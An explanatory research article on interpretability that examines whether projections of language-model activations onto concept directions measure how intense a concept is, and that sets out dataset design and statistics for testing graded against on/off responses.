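# Do projections onto concept directions track how intense a concept is in the input?

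## What does a projection measure, and why might it track intensity?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer adds something to it, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" ends up different in a text about fishing than in one about mortgages. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, the several thousand numbers in an activation give a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where length, angle and direction have the same meaning as on paper.

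Researchers have found that many concepts seem to have a direction in these models' activation space. For example, the difference between the activations for a gloomy sentence and a cheerful version of it points in roughly the same direction as the difference for another such pair. This suggests that we could measure how cheerful a new text is by how far its activation lies along the cheerfulness direction. But most directions are derived from texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, and researchers usually check whether the projection separates those two groups. That check doesn't show whether the projection keeps rising as the concept goes from mild to extreme.

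### From two poles to a direction

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, the poles: say, positive and negative film reviews. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them within each pole and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

The result is a concept direction, and the method is called difference in means. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses it for two-sided concepts such as valid against invalid, taking the activation at the last token before the model's answer. It sorts inputs into the two poles by the model's own answers, right or wrong, because the aim is to find what the model classifies as valid.

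Researchers differ in which tokens they read activations from and how they find the direction. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) list the last token, the token that names the concept, and an average over all tokens as common places to read. They prefer poles made of matched pairs, since two texts that differ only in the concept isolate it better. The direction can also come from the weights of a probe, which is a simple, usually linear model trained to predict the pole from the activation.

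All of this throws degree away. A reviewer who quite liked the film and a reviewer who thought it the best of the decade land in the same pile with the same label. (One can fit a direction to graded ratings instead, but that is a different recipe.)

### Projection and cosine

To score a new text, divide the concept direction by its own length, so that it has length one, and take the dot product with the text's activation $h$. That is the projection:

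$$p = h \cdot \hat{d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a simulation study with language-model agents, uses this formula to score short scenarios against a direction for perceived threat. The other common readout, cosine similarity, also divides by the length of the activation:

$$\cos(h, d) = \frac{h \cdot \hat{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

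Cosine therefore depends only on the angle between the two, and runs from −1 to 1.

Projection and cosine similarity can rank the same texts differently. Suppose activations had two numbers, and positive reviews averaged (2, 3) while negative ones averaged (−1, −1). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a mildly positive review is at (1, 1) and a rave is at (3, 2), the mild one projects to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and the rave to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Dividing by their lengths, 1.41 and 3.61, gives cosines of 0.99 and 0.94. The rave has the larger projection because it lies further along the direction, but it has the smaller cosine because it also lies further off to the side.

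It gets worse, because cosine also depends on where zero is. Real activations do not sit around zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes each one as a component that all words share plus a component specific to the word, and subtracts the shared part before doing anything else. In the toy example, take the midpoint between the two poles, (0.5, 1), as the new zero. The ranking by cosine flips:

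| Review | Activation | Projection | Cosine | Projection after centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Rave | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 0.94 | 2.3 | 0.85 |

Both projections drop by 1.1, so their order and the gap between them don't change. This makes projection the more natural candidate for a measure of intensity, but it has its own weakness, because it depends on the activation's scale. Doubling an activation doubles its projection, whatever caused the doubling. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that activations grow longer through the layers, so a projection of 3 at one layer does not represent the same amount as a projection of 3 at a later layer.

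### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect a projection to track a concept's intensity is the linear representation hypothesis, which in its basic form holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "man". They counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025, and found that many assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. The oldest use they found, from cognitive science in 1976, was about degree, specifically whether people encode numbers along a mental number line.

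The modern version owes its popularity to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wrote an activation as a sum in which each feature (roughly, a concept that the network has learned) has a direction $w_i$ and a value $x_i$:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The formula leaves room for degree, since $x_i$ can be any number, but their definition does not identify that number with intensity. Chris Olah made the link explicit when he revisited the definition in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He now required that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature represent the same feature at a different intensity, a property he called "Intensity as Scaling". Others may have stated the idea earlier. Wehner and colleagues include the same claim in their statement of the hypothesis and credit it to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues.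 That credit looks doubtful, because none of the three claims in Lee and colleagues' summary of the paper is about how much of a concept is present. The claims, all about pairs of opposites, are that the pairs share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

If Olah's version is right, a graded projection nearly follows. Give $w_1$ length one, allow for a constant offset $b$, and project:

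$$h \cdot w_1 = b \cdot w_1 + x_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} x_j \,(w_j \cdot w_1)$$

The offset is the same for every text, and the middle term is the intensity. The final sum is interference from every other feature whose direction is not at a right angle to $w_1$. There will be some such features because, as Elhage and colleagues argue, networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

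One gap is that storing intensity by scaling doesn't by itself guarantee that a linear function can read it back out. Olah considered adding this as a third requirement but didn't, because he was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition. He noted that it follows from the other requirements when features are one-dimensional and well separated. The whole note comes with a request to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. The other gap is that the researcher doesn't know $w_1$ in advance. Applying the difference-in-means formula to the same sum gives a blend of every feature whose average differs between the poles. If the positive reviews also happen to be more formal, the direction will include some formality.

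### What two poles leave open

Much current work nonetheless assumes that projections measure degree as well as presence. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, includes the encoding of feature strength by magnitude in the hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) interprets the hypothesis as predicting that the projection varies with the presence of a property. The interpretability tool in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) builds a direction from 25 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair from each side of a concept. According to its instructions, the sign of the score indicates the side and its size indicates "how strongly". The worked example is gender, for which it is hard to say what "how strongly" would mean.

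Twenty-five such pairs cannot show whether projections track intensity, because they contain only two levels. Suppose all negative reviews project below zero, and there are equal numbers of mild, strong and extreme positive reviews. In one model, these positive reviews project to 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4 respectively. In a second, they all project to 2.4, and in a third, they project to 3.4, 2.4 and 1.4. In all three models, a threshold at zero sorts every review correctly and the average projection of positive reviews is 2.4. A researcher who looks only at how well the projections separate positive from negative reviews therefore can't distinguish a graded response from an on/off or reversed one.

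*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability, where a linear classifier can tell a concept's values apart, from having a direction, where changing the value from $a$ to $b$ and nothing else always moves the representation along the same line. This line can differ between pairs of values, so the step from mild to strong could point one way and the step from strong to extreme another. Even the second condition is therefore too weak for measuring intensity, which requires a single direction along which both steps increase the projection.

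Real models represent some ordered quantities linearly and others along curves. Among the findings that Lee and colleagues collect, latitude, longitude and the release dates of books are linear, while days of the week lie on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. If a curve bends back far enough, the projection onto a straight line rises and then falls along it. How well a linear probe works also depends on choosing the right concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. By analogy, a flat projection might mean that a model does not represent degrees of harm, or that it represents degrees of a related concept instead of the one the researcher had in mind.

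### Three things a higher projection could mean

If a projection is higher for one text than for another, the concept may be more intense in the first text, as when one review is more enthusiastic than another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, accept this interpretation for properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, but reject it for entities and all-or-nothing properties. Nothing can be the Golden Gate Bridge to a higher degree, so a large projection onto a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction means that the text gives strong evidence of the bridge or makes it salient. Evidence and salience also vary for concepts that come in degrees, so a higher projection for one of these concepts might not mean that it is more intense.

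A higher projection could also mean that more of the text is about the concept. A long review with a dozen lukewarm compliments contains more praise than the single word "sublime", and it may score higher, depending on how a researcher pools the tokens. Ratings can have the same ambiguity. Elsewhere in the July 2024 updates, Anthropic had its model Claude score texts from 0 to 10 for how relevant a concept was, telling it to weigh how often the concept came up and how central it was. That scale is sensible for finding texts on a topic, but even a perfect match between projections and these scores would not show that projections track intensity.

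The remaining possibility is certainty, and it has the best theoretical backing. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a model's output will be in French. The quantity that is linear in the activation is the log-odds of French:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{French})}{1 - P(\text{French})} = w \cdot h + c$$

At a probability of 90% the log-odds are 2.2, and at 99.9% they are 6.9. The activation has moved a long way along the direction and nothing has become more French. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and derives the directions from the probabilities: if a model has learned the correct log-odds for a concept, the steps that change that concept all run parallel. One of the main arguments for expecting concept directions in the first place is thus an argument about how sure the model is. (It may not reach far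 into the network. Lee and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind cover only the last layer, while sentiment probes do best in the middle ones.)

The certainty that a sentence expresses a concept can easily differ from the concept's intensity. "The soup was slightly too salty and I didn't enjoy it" is plainly negative but only mildly so. "Well, that was quite an evening" could be a furious complaint or no complaint at all. In most datasets, though, the extreme cases tend to be the clear ones, so a projection that tracked only certainty would still rise from mild to extreme cases. Testing whether a projection tracks intensity therefore requires inputs where the concept is unmistakable at every level and only its strength changes.

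### Adding a direction is a different experiment

Steering, a popular experiment, tests how a model's later layers respond to a change in its activations, not how the projection responds to inputs. A researcher adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations, and people or another model rate the text the model then generates. Wehner and colleagues describe the rationale in terms of intensity, with a larger multiple expected to produce more of the concept. Often it does, but adding $\lambda \hat{d}$ raises the projection by exactly $\lambda$ whatever the input was, so the experiment cannot show whether the projection tracks the concept's intensity in the input.

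In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) class reading a direction as evidence of correlation and intervening on it as evidence of cause. They warn that a direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for controlling it. Steering is also inconsistent. Braun tested it on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and found it more reliable when the two poles were better separated along the direction. This finding also concerns only the two poles, not the levels between them.

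Steering along a direction can have a graded effect on the output even if the projection doesn't track how intense the concept is in the input. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of their models to ten times its normal maximum, and the model responded as if it were the bridge. Increasing the activation made the bridge dominate the conversation more. Similarly, larger pushes along a fear direction could produce more fearful prose even if the model's projection onto that direction were identical for a creaking stair and a house on fire.

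## How are inputs of graded intensity built?

To test whether a projection rises with intensity, researchers need texts at several known levels of intensity. They can collect existing texts and ask raters how intense each one is, or write new texts to chosen levels. Collected texts are realistic, but people who feel strongly also write differently, so intensity varies along with other features of the writing. Texts written for the test avoid much of this problem, but what changes between levels may not be the concept itself.

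### Collected texts

Suppose raters score three posts for fear from 1 to 9. "Bit nervous about tomorrow" gets 3, "Can't sleep, keep checking the locks" gets 6, and "SOMEONE IS IN THE HOUSE!!!" gets 9. The scores put the posts in the right order, but a direction that responded only to capitals and exclamation marks would also rank the last post highest.

Real collections have the same flaw. For *Modelling Valence and Arousal in Facebook posts* (2016), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Schwartz and colleagues had two raters with psychology training score 2,895 posts for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (how calm or worked up). The exclamation mark alone correlated with arousal at 0.77, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The two raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.83. A post that announced the birth of a son and ended in an ellipsis scored 2 out of 9 for arousal.

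Strong feeling is also rare in ordinary prose. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) collected ratings for 10,062 sentences from headlines, blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers and travel guides. *Unveiling Affective Polarization Trends in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) kept only those of 10 to 30 tokens with rescaled ratings above 0.7 or below 0.3, which left 242 sentences for valence and 165 for arousal.

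One remedy is to search for text that expresses strong feeling. To build a set of tweets rated for anger, fear, joy and sadness, Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Understanding Emotions*, searched Twitter with 50 to 100 terms per emotion, chosen at different strengths, such as "miffed" and "fury" for anger. This gives tweets across the scale, but the intensity can often be guessed from the search term alone. They therefore deleted an emotion word, emoticon or emoji from the end of 100 tweets per emotion, so that some tweets would have no obvious keyword.

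Raters also need to know whose feeling to judge. Buechel and Hahn note that a headline about Italy beating France in a World Cup final may be neutral for the journalist but painful for a French reader. They collected separate ratings of the writer's and the reader's emotion, and individual ratings matched the average a little better when raters judged the reader's. A projection might track either one, so it's best to choose which to rate before gathering ratings.

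### Texts written to a level

The tightest control comes from a template in which only a number changes, such as "The hikers ran out of water N hours ago", with N at 1, 6, 24, 48 and 72. Language models also represent the size of numbers, so a projection that rises with N may be tracking the number rather than the danger. A second template, "The hikers have N litres of water left", separates the two explanations because a larger N makes the situation better. N also doesn't measure intensity directly, since going from 1 hour to 6 multiplies it by six and is mostly an inconvenience, while going from 48 to 72 multiplies it by 1.5 and may kill someone.

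A language model can also rewrite a neutral sentence to express slight, moderate and extreme levels of a concept such as anger. "The meeting ran late" might become "The meeting ran late, which was a bit annoying", then "The meeting ran late again and I was angry", then "The meeting ran ridiculously late and I am absolutely, completely livid". The rewrites sound natural, but they tend to get longer and pick up intensifiers as they get stronger.

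*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the drift in length by using fixed wording. It tested whether emotional prefixes change a model's accuracy on medical exam questions, and its three levels of fear were "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Only the adverb changes, so a direction that responded only to "extremely" would seem to track the intensity of fear. Such a direction would also respond to "I am extremely punctual", which makes that sentence a good control. The bottom level is doubtful as well, because most people wouldn't take "I am afraid" to mean slight fear.

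An even simpler method uses ordered adjectives, such as "The tea was warm", "The tea was hot" and "The tea was scalding". These sentences contain little besides the adjective, so other differences between the adjectives can also affect the projection. Few scales have more than four or five good words, and the strong ones are usually rarer and go with different nouns. Tea can be scalding, for example, but a summer usually isn't. A projection that rises along the series could therefore reflect the words each adjective usually appears with rather than its intensity.

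Finally, a researcher can mix fearful and neutral sentences in different proportions. For example, a ten-sentence paragraph might contain 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10 fearful sentences, with the rest about train timetables. The proportions are exact, but they measure how much of the text is about fear rather than how intense the fear is. Mixed paragraphs are still useful for measuring how a projection responds to quantity, so that researchers don't mistake that for a response to intensity.

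### Rated datasets and how well raters agree

Several collections already have human ratings. The largest, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), rates 44,928 words and another 10,073 phrases for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control). The tweets above come from *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018), a shared task with 75 teams. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) uses Fiction4, a literary set with poems by Sylvia Plath, prose by Hemingway, Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns. For *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann, 2026), ChatGPT wrote conversational phrases and two people scored them for eight emotions, valence and arousal.

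| Dataset | Items | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC VAD v2.1 | 44,928 words | −1 to 1 | Split-half: valence 0.98, arousal 0.97 |
| EmoBank | 10,062 sentences | 1 to 5 | Alpha: valence 0.34, arousal 0.25 |
| Facebook posts | 2,895 posts | 1 to 9 | Alpha: valence 0.72, arousal 0.82 |
| Fiction4 | 6,300 sentences or lines | 0 to 10 | Alpha: valence 0.67 |
| SemEval-2018, anger | 3,091 tweets | 0 to 1 | Split-half: 0.89 |
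| SemEval-2018, fear | 3,627 tweets | 0 to 1 | Split-half: 0.84 |
| SemEval-2018, joy | 3,011 tweets | 0 to 1 | Split-half: 0.90 |
| SemEval-2018, sadness | 2,905 tweets | 0 to 1 | Split-half: 0.82 |
| SemEval-2018, valence | 2,567 tweets | 0 to 1 | Split-half: 0.92 |
| ChatGPT-written phrases | 1,177 phrases | 0 to 100 (valence −100 to 100) | No figure given |

The last column mixes two statistics that aren't comparable. Krippendorff's alpha, which Lyngbaek and colleagues report for three of the sets, measures how closely individual raters agree, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To compute split-half reliability, researchers split the judgments randomly into two halves, score every item from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores (here by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items). Averaging cancels out much of the individual disagreement,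 so split-half figures are higher on the same data.

EmoBank looks much worse than the Facebook posts in the table, but some of the gap closes once one averages. If a single rating has reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ ratings:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If we treat alpha as $r$, which is only roughly right, the mean of five EmoBank ratings has a reliability of about 0.72 for valence and 0.63 for arousal. The mean of the two Facebook ratings has a reliability of 0.84 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. An alpha of 0.34 doesn't make EmoBank useless, but it is still the noisier set, and its noise would lower the correlation of even a perfect projection.

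The alpha may also understate how well EmoBank's raters agree. Lyngbaek and colleagues list ten raters per sentence, but Buechel and Hahn had five judge the writer's emotion and another five the reader's. If the calculation pooled all ten, some of the disagreement comes from raters answering different questions. Buechel and Hahn report higher figures for the writer's emotion, 0.70 for valence and 0.58 for arousal, but these correlate each rater with an average that includes that rater, which inflates them.

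The sets also measure different things. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues treat arousal as the intensity of the feeling in a post, with a neutral post rated 1. Mohammad and colleagues argue that arousal differs from intensity because it is about how calming or exciting an emotion is. Deep grief, for example, can be intense but quiet. The SemEval scores are therefore the closer match for a direction that stands for one emotion, such as fear, and the arousal ratings are a rough substitute.

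### Harm

Usable ratings of harm are harder to find. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) grades question-and-answer pairs from minor to severe, across 19 categories of harm. But as *CourtGuard* (2026) explains, the safety labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* judge the response, so a dangerous question with a careful answer can count as safe. Someone who fed only the questions to a model would be comparing projections for the questions with ratings of the responses. The labels also come from people and AI tools working together.

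*Paved with True Intents* (2026) uses human ratings of the prompts themselves, on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. The prompts are deliberately borderline, chosen from cases that a strong safety classifier got wrong. When the scale was collapsed into safe and harmful, chance-corrected agreement was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance. On the full scale, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Such disagreements matter less for sorting safe prompts from harmful ones than for testing intensity, which depends on telling neighbouring levels apart.

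*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both text and images, has the best-defined scale. A score of 0 means benign, 1 to 3 means minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible but not lethal harm, and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm. The benchmark also scores severity separately from how well a request hides its purpose, which helps keep intensity apart from certainty. GPT-4o assigned the scores, so I am inclined to keep the bands and have people redo the scoring.

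### Best-worst scaling

Most of the datasets above rely on rating scales. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) criticise these scales because different people score the same item differently, and the same person's scores drift over time. Many people also favour one region of the scale, and the steps can be too coarse for some and too fine for others. When workers rated 180 terms a second time, 37% of the repeat ratings differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points on a nine-point scale.

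Best-worst scaling replaces the number with a comparison. A rater sees four texts and picks the one with the most fear and the one with the least. If A has the most and D the least, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. That settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only B against C. Each text appears in several different sets of four, and its score is

$$s = \frac{\text{times chosen as most} - \text{times chosen as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

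In best-worst scaling, a text that appears eight times and is judged the most fearful five times and the least fearful once scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Scoring 100 texts this way takes about 150 to 200 sets of four, each usually judged by several people, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgments.

With best-worst scaling, raters who disagree about what a 7 means can still agree that a house fire is more frightening than a late bus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored 3,207 words and short phrases with both best-worst scaling and a rating scale, using the same number of annotations for each. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the annotations. The two methods were close for single words (0.98 and 0.96), but not for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong" (0.79 and 0.17).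 Whole sentences often have such complications, so the advantage probably matters more for them. However, each best-worst annotation involves reading four items and making two choices, and the experiment didn't measure the extra effort.

The main drawback of best-worst scores for testing projections is that no score marks the absence of a concept. Every answer adds one "most" and one "least", so if all texts appear equally often, the scores average zero however intense the texts are. Even in a set made up entirely of screams, one would score lowest. Mohammad and colleagues addressed this by reading the tweets in order of score and agreeing on the boundaries between no, low, moderate and high emotion.

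### Design rules

A graded set should have at least five levels. A random ordering would be correct one time in six with three levels, but only one time in 120 with five. Five levels also show more clearly where a response flattens out. Each level needs several texts, because a single sentence can shift the projection for reasons other than intensity. Writing the same scene at every level helps keep the subject matter from changing with the intensity. Texts should be the same length in both words and tokens.

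The lowest level should be a true zero, meaning a text on the same subject with none of the concept in it. On a valence scale, the zero is in the middle and the bottom is the opposite extreme. Fabozzi and colleagues' emotion scales start at a true zero, but their data shows the risk of having too many texts there. Of the 295 test phrases, 206 score zero for fear, which leaves only 89 for all the other levels.

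People should rate the texts without seeing either the projections or the intensity the writer intended. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) instead uses language models as best-worst raters, which costs little. But if the ratings come from the model under test, or a closely related one, a good match between ratings and projections may only show that the model is consistent with itself. Using a model to write the texts is less of a problem, as long as people rate them.

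And wherever numbers carry the intensity, some templates should run the other way, with a larger number meaning a milder situation.

### A five-level set for fear

The following set is about how frightened the narrator is. It uses four sentence frames:

- "The lift stopped between floors, and I felt … until it moved."
- "I heard a creak downstairs and …"
- "Our boat's engine has failed and the waterfall is … metres high."
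- "Our boat's engine has failed and the waterfall is … metres away."

| Level | Lift | Creak | Metres high | Metres away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hungry | went back to reading my book | (see below) | (see below) |
| 1 | uneasy | listened a while before sleeping again | 2 | 400 |
| 2 | anxious | lay awake with the light on | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | frightened | locked my door with shaking hands | 50 | 10 |
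| 4 | terrified | could not breathe, move or scream | 400 | 2 |

Every completed sentence has twelve words, and none has capitals for emphasis, exclamation marks or intensifiers. The lift sentences name the feeling, unlike the creak sentences, so projections onto a direction that responds only to fear words will rise in the first column and stay flat in the second. The lift sentence for zero fear uses "hungry" because "calm" would be the opposite of fear, not its absence.

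The two columns of waterfall sentences use the same four numbers in opposite orders. A projection that tracks fear should rise from level 1 to level 4 in both columns, while one that tracks the size of the number will rise in one and fall in the other. The level 0 sentences put all four numbers into "Our boat's engine is running and the bridge is … metres high" and the same sentence ending in "away". They also show how the numbers affect the projection when there is nothing to fear.

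These levels are only guesses until people have rated them. For example, a fall of 50 metres is already deadly, so raters may see no difference between 50 and 400 metres. The template would then need new numbers. Ten scenes at five levels would give 50 texts, which can be arranged in 100 sets of four, with each text in eight sets. With four raters per set, the number Mohammad and colleagues used, this would require 400 answers. Raters should also be asked whether the narrator is afraid at all, to set the zero point of the scale. Level 1 texts that some raters don't read as fear should be removed, so that certainty about whether the narrator is afraid doesn't vary along with intensity.

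## Which statistics tell a graded response from an on/off one?

Each text in a graded set has a human rating and a projection from the model. A single correlation between the two isn't enough to tell a graded response from an on/off one, because a projection that only switches from off to on can correlate with the ratings as strongly as one that rises at every level, and sometimes more strongly.

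### Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and AUC

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For ratings $x$ and projections $y$ it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

and runs from −1 to 1. Curves lower it. Projections of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on five successive levels rise at every step, but their r is 0.93. A single extreme text can also move r a long way.

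Spearman's rho replaces every value with its rank and computes r on the ranks, so the same five projections have a rho of 1. This suits most intensity scales, because nobody knows whether the step from uneasy to anxious equals the step from frightened to terrified. But rho also ignores how much the projection rises at each step, so projections of 1.00, 1.01, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 also have a rho of 1, although nearly all of the rise comes between the second and third levels.

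Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, describes AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is, and it doesn't change when the scale is stretched, as long as the scores stay in the same order. Because it compares only two classes, an AUC of 1 between calm and terrified texts doesn't show where uneasy texts score.

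### How a switch gets a high rank correlation

Suppose there are equally many texts at each of five levels, numbered 1 to 5, and the projection is purely on/off, with one value for every text at levels 1 and 2 and a higher value for every text at levels 3, 4 and 5. Because the levels have equally many texts, the calculation needs only one text per level. The two "off" texts tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets the average rank, 1.5. The three "on" texts tie for ranks 3 to 5, so each gets 4.

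| Level | Level minus mean | Projection rank | Rank minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |

The products sum to 7.5. The squared deviations sum to 10 for the levels and 7.5 for the ranks, so

$$\rho = \frac{7.5}{\sqrt{10 \times 7.5}} \approx 0.87$$

Real projections rarely tie. Suppose instead that scores vary randomly within the "off" texts and within the "on" texts, but every "on" text still scores above every "off" text. If ranks run from 0 to 1, texts at levels 1 and 2 have an average rank of 0.2, and the others have an average of 0.7. The covariance between level and rank is then 0.3. The standard deviations are 1.41 for the levels and 0.29 for the ranks, so rho is about 0.73. With continuous ratings and a switch at the median, rho is slightly higher,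 at 0.75.

A graded projection that rises by 0.95 standard deviations of the noise at each level has a rho of about 0.81, lower than the perfect switch's. With steps of 0.75 standard deviations, rho falls to 0.74, practically the same as the noisy switch's. So a high rank correlation does not by itself show a graded response, and ranking directions by rho could put switches above graded projections.

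A high rank correlation can also miss a jump in real activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, recorded six models' activations for the numbers 4 to 20 and measured the distance between each pair of numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smooth formula based on the logarithms of the numbers reached a rank correlation of 0.92 with those distances. Adding a fixed jump between 9 and 10 raised it to 0.94, and the formula with the jump fit better at every layer of the main analysis in all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere. The numbers still form a gradient, however, and these are distances between whole activations, not projections.

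The same jump could affect the waterfall sentences, whose numbers (2, 10, 50 and 400) gain a digit between 2 and 10 and again between 50 and 400. If the projection moves at those two steps but not between 10 and 50, the number of digits may be the cause.

### Comparing neighbouring levels

The simplest remedy is to compute AUC separately for each pair of neighbouring levels. If the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread at both levels, a step of $s$ standard deviations gives

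$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A step of 0.95 therefore gives about 0.75.

| Response | Rho | AUC, 1 vs 5 | 1 vs 2 | 2 vs 3 | 3 vs 4 | 4 vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect switch | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy switch | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even gradient, steps of 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
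| Even gradient, steps of 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Comparing only the extremes makes all four responses look alike, while the neighbouring levels separate them easily.

But this takes a lot of texts. With ten per level, an AUC whose true value is 0.5 will fall between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of samples, so a researcher can't reliably tell a flat step from one of the gradient's steps. Fifty per level narrows the range to about 0.39 to 0.61. Writing the same scene at every level helps remove the differences between scenes, because a researcher can count the scenes in which the stronger version projects higher. Even so, with ten scenes, the stronger version must project higher in at least nine for a two-sided sign test to give a p-value below 0.05.

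AUC also reflects little of a step's size once the noise is small. If all texts at the same level had the same projection, and the projections for the five levels were 1.00, 1.01, 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02, the AUC would be 1 at all four steps. The average rise at each step is therefore worth reporting too, both in raw units and in standard deviations.

### Trend tests

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test asks whether scores tend to rise across ordered groups. It takes every pair of levels and counts the pairs of texts in which the one from the higher level has the higher projection:

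$$U = \sum_{i<j} U_{ij}$$

*Jonckheere-Terpstra test for nonclassical error versus log-sensitivity relationship* (2016) notes that these are the concordant pairs that Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, also counts. If the projection were unrelated to intensity, about half of the pairs would be in the right order.

A noisy switch puts 80% of pairs in the right order, because six of the ten pairs of levels straddle the switch and are always in the right order, and the other four are right half the time. The even gradient with steps of 0.95 reaches 87%. With only ten texts per level, a typical noisy switch has a p-value of around 10⁻⁷. The test is good at ruling out a flat response, but a response with only one rise also passes it.

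A trend test can also give a tiny p-value when the steps between groups are very uneven. *EMoE* (2025), a study of image generators, sorted prompts into four groups by the generator's uncertainty and tested for a trend in how well the images matched their prompts. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the three gaps between neighbouring groups were 0.21, 0.88 and 1.18 standard deviations, equivalent to AUCs of roughly 0.56, 0.73 and 0.80.

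*Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It compares features of speech across three tasks that each speaker performed, using Page's trend test, which is designed for repeated measurements of the same people. A feature counts as a "full gradient" only if the trend and all three pairwise differences are significant and in the predicted direction. Someone who wrote each scene at five levels could apply the same rule to scenes instead of speakers. The study also doesn't treat a nonsignificant difference as evidence that a feature is stable. Likewise, a step should count as flat only if its confidence interval is narrow and close to 0.5, not merely because the interval includes 0.5.

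### Correlation within each class

Another check is to split the texts into those that people judge to have the concept and those they judge not to, and compute the rank correlation within each class. If the noisy switch is exactly at the class boundary, both correlations are zero. (For a perfect switch they are undefined, because all the projections in a class are identical.)

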